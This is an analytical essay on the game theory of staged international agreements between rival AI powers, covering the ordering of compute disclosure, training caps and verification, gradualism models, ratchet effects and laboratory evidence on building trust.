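# The Order of Steps in Staged Agreements That Reveal Capabilities

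## Staged agreements and the problem of order

A staged agreement is carried out in a series of steps, each of which can depend on the one before. Rivals use this form in arms control and trade because neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. But an early step may give one party an advantage well before later steps protect the other, a problem that a single exchange would not create. The order of the steps can then matter as much as their content.

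Suppose that two states, A and B, lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and that both worry about what the next generation of systems could do. They agree to exchange full lists of their data centres in the first year, including each site's location and number of AI chips, and to stop training models above a certain size in the second. Both hand over accurate lists. A month before the cap takes effect, B withdraws. B has given up no training, and it now knows where A's data centres are. A knows where B's are too, but if A keeps most of its chips in four places and B has spread its own over two hundred, the exchange has exposed A far more.

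No agreement of this kind exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch on the deal by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not mention declarations or limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises one proposal, Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in clusters that have passed an audit.

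B's map would have some military value. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, reported attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. It is less clear how much of the map would be new to B. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images for large sites, and located facilities with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An intelligence service would presumably do better. The commentary to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes the largest sites, with computing power equal to more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as hard to hide. So B probably knew about A's biggest data centres already, and the list would mostly add smaller ones. Some of those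 could be sensitive for reasons unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a duty to declare every data centre above 5 megawatts might cover buildings that run a government's classified networks.

### Disclosure, limits and verification

Agreements like the one between A and B combine three kinds of step. In a disclosure, one party tells the other about its capabilities, sites or methods. A limit caps, halts or removes a capability. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to a limit or has declared truthfully.

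Disclosure, verification and limits each seem to need another to come first. A has little reason to stop training on B's word alone, because B could carry on in secret, so A wants verification in place before it accepts a limit. Verification in turn has to come after disclosure, because inspectors can hardly check a cap on training without knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing computing capacity to come under control through declarations that states make on entry, with detection used to find whatever they have hidden. But disclosure is dangerous while B is still free to race, so A would like the limit to come before disclosure.

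The circularity is not complete, because a state can check some limits without the other side's help. Coe and Vaynman (2019) found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most Cold War agreements covered arms that could be checked this way. Where checking requires access, they describe a trade-off between showing enough to prove compliance and showing so much that security suffers.

The steps also differ in how far a party can undo them. A state that has paused training can start again, though it will not get the lost months back, and it can send inspectors home. Disclosure is irreversible. After B exits, A can refuse to send more lists, but it cannot make B forget the one it sent. Some limits are nearly as hard to undo, because a state that has destroyed its chips may need years to replace them.

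### The temptation to break the cap

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of the problem A and B face, called the "prisoner's dilemma". Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the RAND Corporation, tested it on two colleagues in 1950. The name came later, from a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. The table applies it to the cap on training. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

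| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the cap** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the cap, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks the cap, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. In both cases A gets more by breaking the cap, which game theorists call defection. The same holds for B, so two parties who each reason correctly end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. The exact numbers do not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to break the deal alone (here 5), R the reward for mutual restraint (3), P the punishment when both break it (1), and S the "sucker" payoff for keeping it alone (0).

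AI powers may not actually face this ranking. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause, and the outcome depends heavily on how bad each state thinks losing control of AI would be. When the two are close in capability and think it would not be very bad, a race is the only stable outcome. When they think it would be worse, the game can become one of trust, in which each prefers to pause as long as the other does. In the table, this means lowering the 5 to less than 3. A state might still break such a deal if it feared its rival was about to, but it would not want to cheat a partner it trusted. The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case, so an order of steps that works there should also work in the trust game.

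### Enforcement without a court

Two companies in this position could sign a contract and let a court punish whichever broke it, but major powers have no such court over them. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto any attempt by the United Nations Security Council to enforce a judgment. Major powers must therefore rely on the kind of agreement that Telser (1987) describes in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*. Such an agreement lasts only while each party believes it is better off continuing it than ending it. The parties judge violations for themselves, and their only remedy is to end the agreement.

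Ending the agreement can be a sufficient penalty for a violation if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose A and B face the choice in the table every year, and the relationship continues after each year with probability p. Each keeps the cap until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again. A party that always complies has an expected total payoff of 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, or 3/(1 − p). A party that breaks the cap now gets 5 this year and 1 in each later year that the relationship continues, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Compliance is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more. In general, the condition is p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Game theorists call p the "shadow of the future", and discounting later payoffs has the same mathematical effect as a chance that the relationship ends.

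This calculation assumes that A notices a breach within the year. If B can cheat for two years before A finds out, B collects the 5 twice, and p has to be about 0.71 or higher. The cap can also fail if both sides know which round is the last. A breach in the final round cannot be punished later, so both will break the cap then. Knowing that, they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in experiments mostly do not behave this way until the last few rounds. Still, a fixed final step can lead the parties to a staged agreement to reason this way, unless they go on gaining from the agreement after that step.

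Disclosure can strengthen B's incentive to breach even if B's aims have not changed since it signed. Suppose that B, once it has A's list, would gain 6 instead of 5 in the year of a breach and 2 instead of 1 in each later year, because the knowledge stays useful. The minimum p needed to keep B in the agreement then rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the knowledge is worth so much that B gets 3 or more in every year after a breach, no chance of future dealings short of certainty will keep B in the agreement. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

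### Aims and capabilities

So far we have assumed that A and B know each other's payoffs. In practice, each has private information about its own aims or capabilities. A can learn about B's capabilities from B's list of data centres, but almost nothing about B's aims, because a government that means to honour the cap could hand over the same list as one that means to leave in the eleventh month.

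Asking a rival does not help much. When a state can say anything without penalty, it will say whatever brings it the best treatment, so its rival learns nothing from the statement, as Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it was true, and the warning had little effect on them. A state that explains its capabilities may also weaken them. Before the war of 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan might have won better terms by showing Russia how strong it was. But the Russians had no reason to believe a claim without evidence, and explaining how Japan planned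 to win could have ruined the plan.

States can reach an agreement while doubting each other's aims, and the doubt may even help. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when states grow less sure of each other's incentives to comply. A state convinced that its rival will cheat won't sign, but if it comes to see the chances as closer to even, it may take the risk if it gets intrusive monitoring. American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate in September 1987, three months before the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

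### How an early step can hurt the party that takes it

An early step can do damage in three ways. The simplest is that the rival learns something it can use, such as A's map or a training method that B could copy. Coe and Vaynman mention inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons and learn things that make the base easier to attack. B can benefit from such knowledge without leaving the agreement, since it can copy a method while keeping every promise. But the knowledge does raise B's exit value, meaning what B would gain by leaving now, including the use of what it has learned.

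An early step can also improve the rival's bargaining position without any breach. Parties to a staged agreement often settle the details of later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. If A's list shows fewer chips than B had feared, B can hold out for a stricter cap on A or a looser one on itself. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation between states as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem, and shows that a long shadow of the future makes a deal easier to enforce but gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms, because the terms will last. The high p that deters B from cheating therefore also makes it more damaging for A to reveal a weakness before the terms are final.

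The gravest harm is losing the power to retaliate. Repeated play restrains B only because A can push B's yearly payoff down from 5 to 1 after a breach. If A has dismantled its chips, or if B pulls too far ahead while A is restarting, B keeps getting 5 a year for good, and no value of p makes it stay in the agreement. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. They know each other's preferences perfectly, but the prospect of many future meetings doesn't help them, because the one who trusts wrongly will be dead. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds a common mechanism behind several forms of it, including preventive war and preemptive attack. AI powers may have more time than gunslingers. In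 Gan's illustrative calibration, a leader that is six months ahead and stops on its own has 12 months before the follower catches up.

Protecting against one of these harms can make another worse. If A withholds its list until the cap is in force, its sites stay secret for longer, but A must then stop training without being able to check B and may discover a breach too late to respond.

Telser's condition can test any proposed order if one applies it at every stage, not only at signing. At each stage, each party compares what it expects from the remaining steps and the years after them with its exit value at that moment, which must include the gains from a secret breach as well as those from an open withdrawal. The agreement between A and B could have passed this test on the day they signed it and failed on the day the lists changed hands. The main question for the subject is which order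 of disclosure, limits and verification ensures that no party ever gains more by leaving than by staying.

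## Why cooperation is built in steps, and how large each should be

Cutting an agreement into small pieces can keep a party's exit value below what it expects from staying. Thomas Schelling made the case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever pays first risks the other never paying. If they split the money into many small payments, neither has to risk more than one payment at a time, and each can stop when the other stops.

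Economists have since built two families of models on this idea, with opposite implications for the size of the steps. If steps are irreversible and each party knows what the other wants, the first step should be the largest. If each party fears that the other may be planning to cheat, the steps should start small and grow.

### Steps that nobody can take back

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two parties who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a higher level makes the party that chooses it worse off and the other better off. The level could represent the share of a state's data centres that it has disclosed, or the share of its weapons that it has destroyed.

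Because the steps are irreversible, A does not have to worry that B will take back what B has given. But A also cannot punish a breach in the usual way, by taking back what it has given B. It can only refuse to give more.

To see what this penalty can support, write π(own level, other's level) for a party's payoff in one period, and δ for the weight it gives to a payoff one period later. This δ does the same work as the probability p that the relationship continues. Suppose that both parties plan to follow the levels c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. A party that cheats in period t stays at its old level, cₜ₋₁, while its partner moves up to cₜ. After that neither ever moves again, and the cheating party collects the same payoff for good. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

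π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ)/(1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + δ²π(cₜ₊₂, cₜ₊₂) + …

The condition has to hold in every period. Lockwood and Thomas show that its two sides are equal in every period on the path that is best for both parties, because the parties could use any slack to cooperate more at an earlier date.

In the numerical example, a party's payoff is the other's level minus half the square of its own, and the discount factor δ is 0.8. When both are at level c, each gets c − c²/2. This is highest at full cooperation, c = 1, where each party gets 0.5 a year. If the parties could reverse their steps, they could move to full cooperation at once, because a party that stayed at zero would get 1 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while complying would give it 0.5 every year, worth 2.5 in total. If steps are irreversible, the jump fails because a party that stays at zero gets 1 every year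 for ever, worth 5 in total.

So the parties have to climb. To find how fast, compare cheating this year with complying this year and cheating next year. Complying costs a party an extra (cₜ² − cₜ₋₁²)/2 in this and every later year. In return it gets its partner's next increase, cₜ₊₁ − cₜ, from next year on. The two balance when the next increase equals the yearly cost of the last one divided by 0.8, so that each step pays for the one before it, with interest. Adding up these equations from the start shows that the next level is always the first level plus the square of the current level divided by 1.6. The highest first level that works is 0.4, which gives

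next level = 0.4 + (current level)²/1.6

| Year | Level | Increase | Payoff to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.056 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.037 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.620 | 0.027 | 0.428 |
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.009 | 0.452 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0 | 0.480 |

One can check the first year directly. A party that stays at zero while its partner moves to 0.4 gets 0.4 a year forever, which is worth 2 in total at a discount factor of 0.8. The payoffs in the last column, continued forever and discounted in the same way, also total 2.

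The first step is the largest because a party loses little by giving ground at low levels. Moving from 0 to 0.4 lowers its payoff by 0.08 a year, which an increase of 0.1 by its partner offsets. The second step lowers its payoff by 0.045 a year, which an increase of 0.056 offsets. Starting above 0.4 does not work. From a first level of 0.5, the same rule gives later levels of 0.66, 0.77, 0.87, 0.97 and 1.09. The last of these is past full cooperation, where further steps leave both parties worse off. Neither party would take such steps, so the promise of them could no longer support the early ones.

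### Why there can be no known last step

Suppose both parties know that the step in year ten is the last. A party that skips it avoids the burden and loses nothing, because its partner has no further increases to withhold. Both will therefore skip it. The step before it then becomes the last, so they will skip that too, and so on back to the first step. The same thing happens when both sides know which round of their dealings is the last. In the example, the parties avoid this only by increasing their cooperation a little every year without end.

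A known last step is ruinous to a staged agreement even if the two sides go on dealing with each other forever. A and B may both keep benefiting long after the last step, but those benefits give neither a reason to be honest at that step if the other can't take them away. A schedule that ends with destroying the last prohibited chips would have this problem, but one that ends with a pause in training might not, since either side could start training again.

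The parties also cannot reach full cooperation, however many steps they take. Suppose both are at 0.9 and consider moving to 1. The move would raise each party's payoff from 0.495 to 0.5, a gain of 0.005 a year, but a party that stayed at 0.9 while its partner moved would save 0.095 a year. Near full cooperation, the joint gain from another step shrinks towards zero, while the saving from skipping it does not. Lockwood and Thomas prove that, when payoffs change smoothly, the best path stops short of full cooperation, at the level where the payoff a party loses by taking a small extra step, divided by the payoff it gains when its partner takes the same step, equals δ. In the example, this ratio equals the level itself, so the limit is 0.8.

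The shortfall need not matter much, since at 0.8 each party gets 96% of the payoff from full cooperation. The first step alone brings 64%. More frequent steps reduce the loss further. If the parties were just as patient but moved every month instead of every year, δ would be about 0.98, which would make the first level 0.49 and the limit 0.98.

The loss can be large if most of the benefit arrives at the end. Lockwood and Thomas give a case in which a party's benefit jumps when its partner completes the last bit of cooperation. Neither party ever gets that jump, no matter how patient both are, and the average payoff approaches 0.5, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation. Disarmament could be like this if a rival's last few weapons are the ones that matter.

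### Shared projects, alternating moves and disarmament

Two earlier papers found gradual cooperation in paying for shared projects. In Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), two partners take turns paying towards a project, and neither can get its money back. In Marx and Matthews's *Dynamic Voluntary Contributions to a Public Project*, everyone can pay at the same time. Lockwood and Thomas show that the two-player version of Marx and Matthews's model, with no bonus for finishing, is a special case of their own model, and they solve that case exactly.

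Suppose that every dollar paid in is worth 67 cents to each of the two players. Together they gain 33 cents on the dollar, but a player who pays alone loses 33. If δ is 0.5 or less, nobody pays anything. If δ is 0.8, each player pays 37.5% of its share at once, and every later payment is 62.5% of the one before, so the total is 61% after two rounds and 76% after three. The steps shrink here too, but because the benefits are proportional to the payments, the total gets arbitrarily close to the full amount, though it never reaches it. Proportional benefits also create a sharp threshold, so players who are slightly too impatient do not cooperate at all.

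Parties that alternate small disclosures with small limits lose something by not moving together. Lockwood and Thomas find that any schedule that holds when the parties take turns would also hold if they could move at the same time, but some schedules hold only when the moves are simultaneous. With proportional benefits, the loss shrinks towards nothing as the parties become more patient. In Admati and Perry's model, however, neither partner contributes anything if neither would be willing to finish the project alone, even when the project is worth more to the two together than it costs. This can change when the partners move simultaneously.

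An earlier version of the paper, Lockwood and Thomas (1999), applies the argument to nuclear disarmament. Immediate total disarmament might suit both countries, but each would rather keep its own stockpile while the other destroys one, so they have to disarm gradually. (Gradual tariff cuts need another explanation, since a state can always raise a tariff again.)

Both versions also cover steps that a party can partly undo, such as when a state can rebuild a small, fixed percentage of what it has destroyed. This makes a breach more tempting, because the state can now undo earlier steps as well as refuse new ones. It also lets the other side punish a breach in the same way. Lockwood and Thomas find that the extra punishment outweighs the extra temptation, so a little reversibility supports more cooperation. With any reversibility at all, sufficiently patient parties could move to full cooperation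 at once. At a given level of patience, though, gradual steps are still needed if the reversibility is small. For A and B, this is an argument for storing some surplus chips under seal instead of crushing them, as long as the other side would notice if the chips left storage.

The model fits the exchange of site lists less well than it fits disarmament. The two parties in the model are identical, but A and B are not. A party that cheats in the model can only stop giving, whereas B could use A's map to do further damage. Each party in the model also knows exactly what the other wants.

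### A partner who may be a cheat

B's list reveals its capabilities but not its aims, so A has to deal with B without knowing whether B means to honour the cap. The economist Joel Watson built a series of models of this kind of doubt. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), two partners choose the stakes of their relationship together but decide separately whether to cooperate. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson finds that the partners generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time. If both are honest, this can lead to lasting cooperation, however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

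*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) presents a version that shows when a cheat will act. In each period, A sets the stakes between 0 and 1, and B then either cooperates or breaches. If B cooperates, each side gets a payoff equal to the stakes. If B breaches, it gets x times the stakes, A loses an amount proportional to the stakes, and the relationship ends. Only B knows x. In the paper's illustrations δ is about 0.905, so cooperating forever at constant stakes is worth about 10.5 times as much as cooperating for one period. B can therefore be content to cooperate for good if x is below 10.5. If x is higher, B is what this section calls a cheat and will breach sooner or later.

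How soon depends on how fast the stakes are rising. Take a cheat with x = 30 when the stakes are 0.1. By breaching now it gets 3. If A plans to double the stakes to 0.2, the cheat can cooperate once for 0.1 and then breach for 6, which is worth 5.5 today, so it waits. If A plans to go only to 0.105, waiting is worth 2.95 and the cheat breaches now. The break-even growth rate comes from setting the two payoffs equal:

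next stakes / current stakes = (x − 1)/(δx)

For x = 30 this is 1.068, so the cheat waits whenever the stakes are about to grow by more than 6.8%. A milder cheat, with x = 11.5, waits whenever they are about to grow by more than 0.9%.

A small first step therefore proves very little if a large one follows it. If B knows that stakes of 0.2 come next, it would keep its word at 0.1 whether it was honest or a patient cheat. If the next stakes were only 0.105, keeping its word would be evidence that B is not one of the worst cheats, because they would already have cheated at 0.1.

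Two of Hua and Watson's illustrations show this more starkly. In both, 38% of possible partners are honest, the cheats have values of x between 11.5 and 30, and the stakes reach 1 in period 30. The schedule on which every cheat breaches in the first period has the larger first step, as the break-even growth rates imply. Its stakes start at about 0.77 and rise by 0.9% a period, which gives no cheat a reason to wait. On the other schedule, the stakes start at about 0.15 and rise by 6.8% a period, and no cheat breaches until period 30.

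A does not always want to expose cheats early. If a breach harms A more than even the worst cheat gains from it, A does best when all the cheats breach at the beginning. If it harms A less than the mildest cheat gains, A does better to benefit from their cooperation for as long as it lasts. The first case probably applies to states that fear a rival's breakthrough in AI.

### Keeping to a slow schedule

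A would abandon either of those schedules if it could change its mind. On the flat one, B's cooperation in the first period shows that B is honest, so A has no reason to keep raising the stakes by only 0.9% a period and would want to go straight to full stakes of 1. But a cheat that expects this will cooperate in the first period and breach in the second, so cooperation in the first period no longer shows that B is honest. On the steep schedule, A would rather stop raising the stakes as period 30 approaches, because it knows that every cheat is about to breach.

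Hua and Watson look for schedules that A would never want to change in this way. In these schedules, the stakes start low and rise gradually. The cheats with the most to gain from a breach do so first, and milder ones follow as the stakes grow. Once the last cheat has breached, the stakes stay at their maximum. The stakes grow fastest at the start and more slowly as the remaining cheats become milder, because a mild cheat needs less encouragement to wait.

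A staged agreement could run into the same difficulty. Two governments whose first exchange goes well will face pressure to speed up, both from within and from each other. If a government that plans to cheat expects this pressure to succeed, its rival learns nothing from the first exchange. Fixing the pace in the treaty helps only if both governments would have much to lose by amending it.

The first step should be smaller when A has more doubts about B, or more to lose. When periods are very short, Hua and Watson's equations give a simple rule for the starting stakes:

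starting stakes = q^(1 + rc)

Here q is the share of possible partners who are honest, r is the rate at which the parties discount the future, and c is A's loss from a breach relative to the gain from one unit of time's cooperation at the same stakes. With r at 0.1 and c at 1, A should start at 30% of full stakes if a third of possible partners are honest and at 17% if a fifth are. If A would lose ten times as much from a breach, the 30% falls to 11%. When honest partners are rare, cooperation is possible because A can start small. If A had to choose between full stakes and none, it would choose none if q were low enough.

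### What happens in the laboratory

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play 1,100 two-round prisoner's dilemmas in total, with a new partner each time. In each round, a player could either take some points or give the partner three times as many. The points a player could take always added up to 10 over the two rounds, and a computer split them between the rounds at random.

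Players cooperated far more often in the first round when most of the stakes lay in the second. Only 13% cooperated in the first round when it held all of the stakes, compared with 78% when it held a tenth. Much of this early cooperation did not last. Among the 894 games with something at stake in both rounds, 232 began with both players cooperating. In the second round of those 232 games, both players cooperated again in only 26 and both defected in 127. The second round was also known to be the last, so theory would predict defection there whatever the first round had been like.

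Even so, players earned more when they started small. The two players' combined earnings, which could range from 20 to 60 points, averaged about 25 when all the stakes fell in one round, 31.2 when the rounds were equal and 32.7 when the second round held 60% of the stakes. The 60% split was a modest improvement over the even one, and it still left the players with only about a third of what they could have gained by cooperating throughout. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that the best second round is one and a half to two times as large as the first. In a later experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, which Hua and Watson describe, players could choose the stakes of the two rounds themselves, and they used small first rounds to build cooperation.

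Gradual increases had a larger effect in a game that gave nobody a reason to cheat. In *One Step at a Time*, Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) put people in Beijing into groups for 12 rounds. In each round, every member could pay a fixed amount or nothing, and those who paid made a profit only if everyone paid. Some groups played for high stakes from the start. Others played six rounds at low stakes before a sudden jump, and in a third set the stakes rose a little in each of the first six rounds. All groups played the last six rounds at the same high stakes. In the final round, 61% of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually succeeded, compared with 33% of those whose stakes had jumped and 17% of those that had started with high stakes.

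The players in that experiment faced something like the trust game that AI powers face in some models. They lacked only confidence, which grew with each small success but was fragile. When the experimenters reshuffled everyone into new groups, people from the gradual groups were at first 12 percentage points more likely than others to pay, but they became less willing when their new partners let them down.

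Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, asked whether having the option of small steps always helps. Players met the same partner repeatedly, with no fixed last round. One player, the sender, chose how far to trust the other, who could return the trust or default. A sender who chose to trust could pick low, medium or high trust in the gradual game, but only high trust in the binary game. In the baseline version, a sender who chose not to trust got 24 points. Low trust earned the sender 32 points if the partner returned it and 20 if not, while high trust earned 56 or 0.

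The experiment had four pairs of these games, which differed in their payoffs and in the share of trustworthy partners, some of whom were played by computers. The gradual game produced higher joint earnings in only one pair, where some of the computers always defaulted and trust paid the sender relatively little. In that pair, many senders in the binary game refused to trust at all. In the other three, most senders were willing to trust, and the option of smaller steps either made no difference to joint earnings or reduced them, because senders spent time on tests they could have skipped. Gradual steps protect the party that extends trust, but they delay benefits that an honest partner could have had from the start, so they are worth using when the alternative is no cooperation.

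Kartal and colleagues chose a game with no fixed end because, when players know which round is the last, the future is worth less with every round that passes. Higher stakes then become harder to justify just when a gradual schedule calls for them. The researchers cite an earlier experiment with employers and workers over a fixed number of rounds, in which the successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the start.

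All of these experiments are closer to Watson's models than to those of Lockwood and Thomas, because each round offered new stakes and a player who had been let down could withdraw completely from the next. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, came closer to the irreversible case. They let players add to a shared fund in small increments and found evidence that the ability to commit to contributions raised the total. This supports splitting a large contribution into pieces, but it does not show that the first piece should be the largest.

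### Large steps first or small steps first

Which of the two kinds of schedule applies depends on whether the parties doubt each other's aims. In Lockwood and Thomas's model there is no such doubt, so the largest step can come first. Each party knows that the other will comply as long as the remaining increases are worth having, and at the start all of them are still to come. In Watson's models, A does not know whether the prospect of future cooperation would be enough to make B comply, and small early steps limit what A loses while it finds out.

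The schedule that begins at 0.4 fails if either party even slightly doubts that the other will comply. Each party is exactly indifferent between complying and holding back, so A gains nothing by complying to make up for the risk that B will not. Suppose that B is honest with probability q and otherwise stays at zero. If A holds back in the first year, it gets 2 from an honest B and nothing from a cheat. If A complies, it still gets 2 from an honest B but loses 0.4 to a cheat, in yearly instalments of 0.08, so A will hold back unless it is certain that B is honest.

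Now suppose the parties take a first step of only 0.1 and, if both comply, continue on the best path from there, which goes to 0.41, 0.50, 0.56 and upwards. If B is honest, A gets 1.70 by complying and 0.5 by holding back. If B is a cheat, A loses 0.025 by complying. A should now comply even if it gives B only a 3% chance of being honest. The smaller first step reduces A's payoff with an honest B from 2 to 1.70.

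That calculation covers only a cheat that holds back at the first step. A cleverer cheat would take the small first step, wait for A to move from 0.1 to 0.41, and then not match that move. To guard against this, the parties would have to split the large second step into several smaller ones, and each added step would further delay the benefits. Once A is reasonably sure of B, it no longer has that reason for caution, so the largest remaining step can come next, followed by smaller ones with no fixed end.

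Disclosure is irreversible and involves doubt about the other party's aims. Irreversibility favours taking the largest step first when the parties trust each other's motives, but it favours a smaller first step when A may be dealing with a cheat, because A cannot recover what it has given away. A may lose a year's benefits if B breaks an ordinary deal, but may bear a cost in every later year if B leaves with A's site list. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss repeated every year forever is worth ten times as much as the same loss suffered once. By Hua and Watson's rule, when a third of possible partners are honest, that difference reduces the right first step from 30% of full stakes to 11%.

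## How revealing a capability early changes later bargaining

Watson's models are about whether B will keep its word. But even an honest B may hold back in the first round, because A will use what it sees there to set the terms of the second. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In centrally planned economies, a factory that did well one year could expect a harder target the next, so its managers kept output down.

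### Why a state would hide that it can afford a deep cut

Suppose A wants B to limit its computing power for two years, and offers concessions, such as looser export controls, in return for each year's limit. A can ask for a small or large cut. How much each year's cut hurts B depends on its spare capacity, which only B knows.

| | Cost of a shallow cut | Cost of a deep cut |
|---|---|---|
| **B has spare capacity** | 1 | 3 |
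| **B is stretched** | 4 | 8 |

If the agreement lasted only one year, A could offer concessions worth 4 for a shallow cut and 6 for a deep one. If B were stretched, it would take the shallow cut and break even. If B had spare capacity, it would gain 3 from either cut, so a tiny bonus would persuade it to take the deep one.

If B takes the deep cut in the first year, it reveals that it has spare capacity. In the second year, A will then ask for the deep cut again and offer only 3 for it, which leaves B with no gain. If B is honest, it therefore gains only 3 over the two years. If it takes the shallow cut and pleads hardship, it gains 3 in each year, so B hides its spare capacity.

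A could try to get B to be honest by offering more in the first year. It would have to pay 9 for the deep cut to match the 6 that B gets by pretending. But a stretched B would then take the deep cut too, gain 1, and refuse the second year's offer of 3, so A would have paid 9 without learning anything. Paying more for the shallow cut does not help, because it makes pretending more attractive by the same amount.

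*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner and a factory whose productivity is either high or low. A high-productivity factory compares what it loses by concealing its productivity in the first period with what it gains in the second. It always conceals if the loss is small, reveals itself if the loss is large enough, and conceals some of the time in between. The planner can sometimes get it to reveal itself by offering more generous terms in the first period. In the example, paying 9 would work if a deep cut cost a stretched B 12 instead of 8.

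The planner may also do better by excluding the less productive factory from the first period. In the example, A would offer 6 for a deep cut in the first year and nothing for a shallow one. If B has spare capacity, it could then pretend to be stretched only by going without a deal for a year, so a payment slightly above 6 would be enough to make it honest. But if B really is stretched, A gets no limit in the first year.

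The problem gets worse when ability can take many values instead of two. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) find that no first-period offer leads every type to reveal itself. A party can always pretend to be slightly weaker than it is, giving up almost nothing now to get better terms later.

The difficulty would disappear if A could commit at the start to paying 6 for a deep cut in both years. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner never loses by committing itself like this, and then ask why planners so rarely do. Others may not believe the promise, a successor may not feel bound by it, and new information may arrive that nobody could have written into the plan. These reasons apply at least as strongly to governments.

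### Weaker or stronger than the rival believed

When a state declares its computing power, it reveals both how much it could give up and how it would fare without an agreement. If state A turns out to have more chips than state B believed, B can ask for deeper cuts. But A would also do better in a race, so B now needs the agreement more.

Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to states A and B together, and they split equally whatever it adds to what they would get from a race. If both believe that each would get 6 from a race, the agreement adds 8 and each ends up with 10. Suppose A's list then shows that A would get only 2 from a race and B would get 10. The agreement still adds 8, but A ends up with 6 and B with 14. If the list had shown A to be stronger by the same margin, A would have ended up with 14 and B with 6.

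A state that is weaker than its rival thinks has reason to hide this when the later terms depend on who would win a race, as does a state that is stronger than its rival thinks when the terms depend on who has more to cut. Negotiators rarely settle in advance which will matter more, so both kinds of state may prefer to reveal little.

### When silence gives a state away

Hiding strength works only if A learns nothing from B's silence. Suppose B's strength is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the value of the terms B gets equals A's estimate of its strength. B can prove its strength at no cost. If A assumes a silent B has the average strength of 5.5, every B at 6 or more will come forward with proof. The average among those still silent is then 3, so a B at 4 or 5 will come forward as well. By the same reasoning, a B at 3 will come forward, and then a B at 2. Only a B at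 1 stays silent, so A can infer its strength from its silence.

States face pressure to disclose their capabilities even when no treaty requires it, because a rival will assume the worst about a state that refuses. Game theorists call this unravelling. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite a 1981 paper by Grossman for the argument and show one way it fails.

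More simply, B may stay silent because the proof itself would expose a secret. If proving its strength leaves B worse off by the equivalent of 3 points, because the inspectors also learn where its sites are vulnerable, then only a B at 8, 9 or 10 will offer proof. The rest stay silent, and A can't tell a 7 from a 1. If the loss is 5 points, no B will offer proof. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security can therefore weaken voluntary disclosure as well as inspection.

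Unravelling also depends on B being able to prove what A wants to know. B can show inspectors the data centres it has, but it can hardly prove that it has no others. If A knows that even an honest B could not prove this, A learns little when B doesn't.

### Deterrence by doubt

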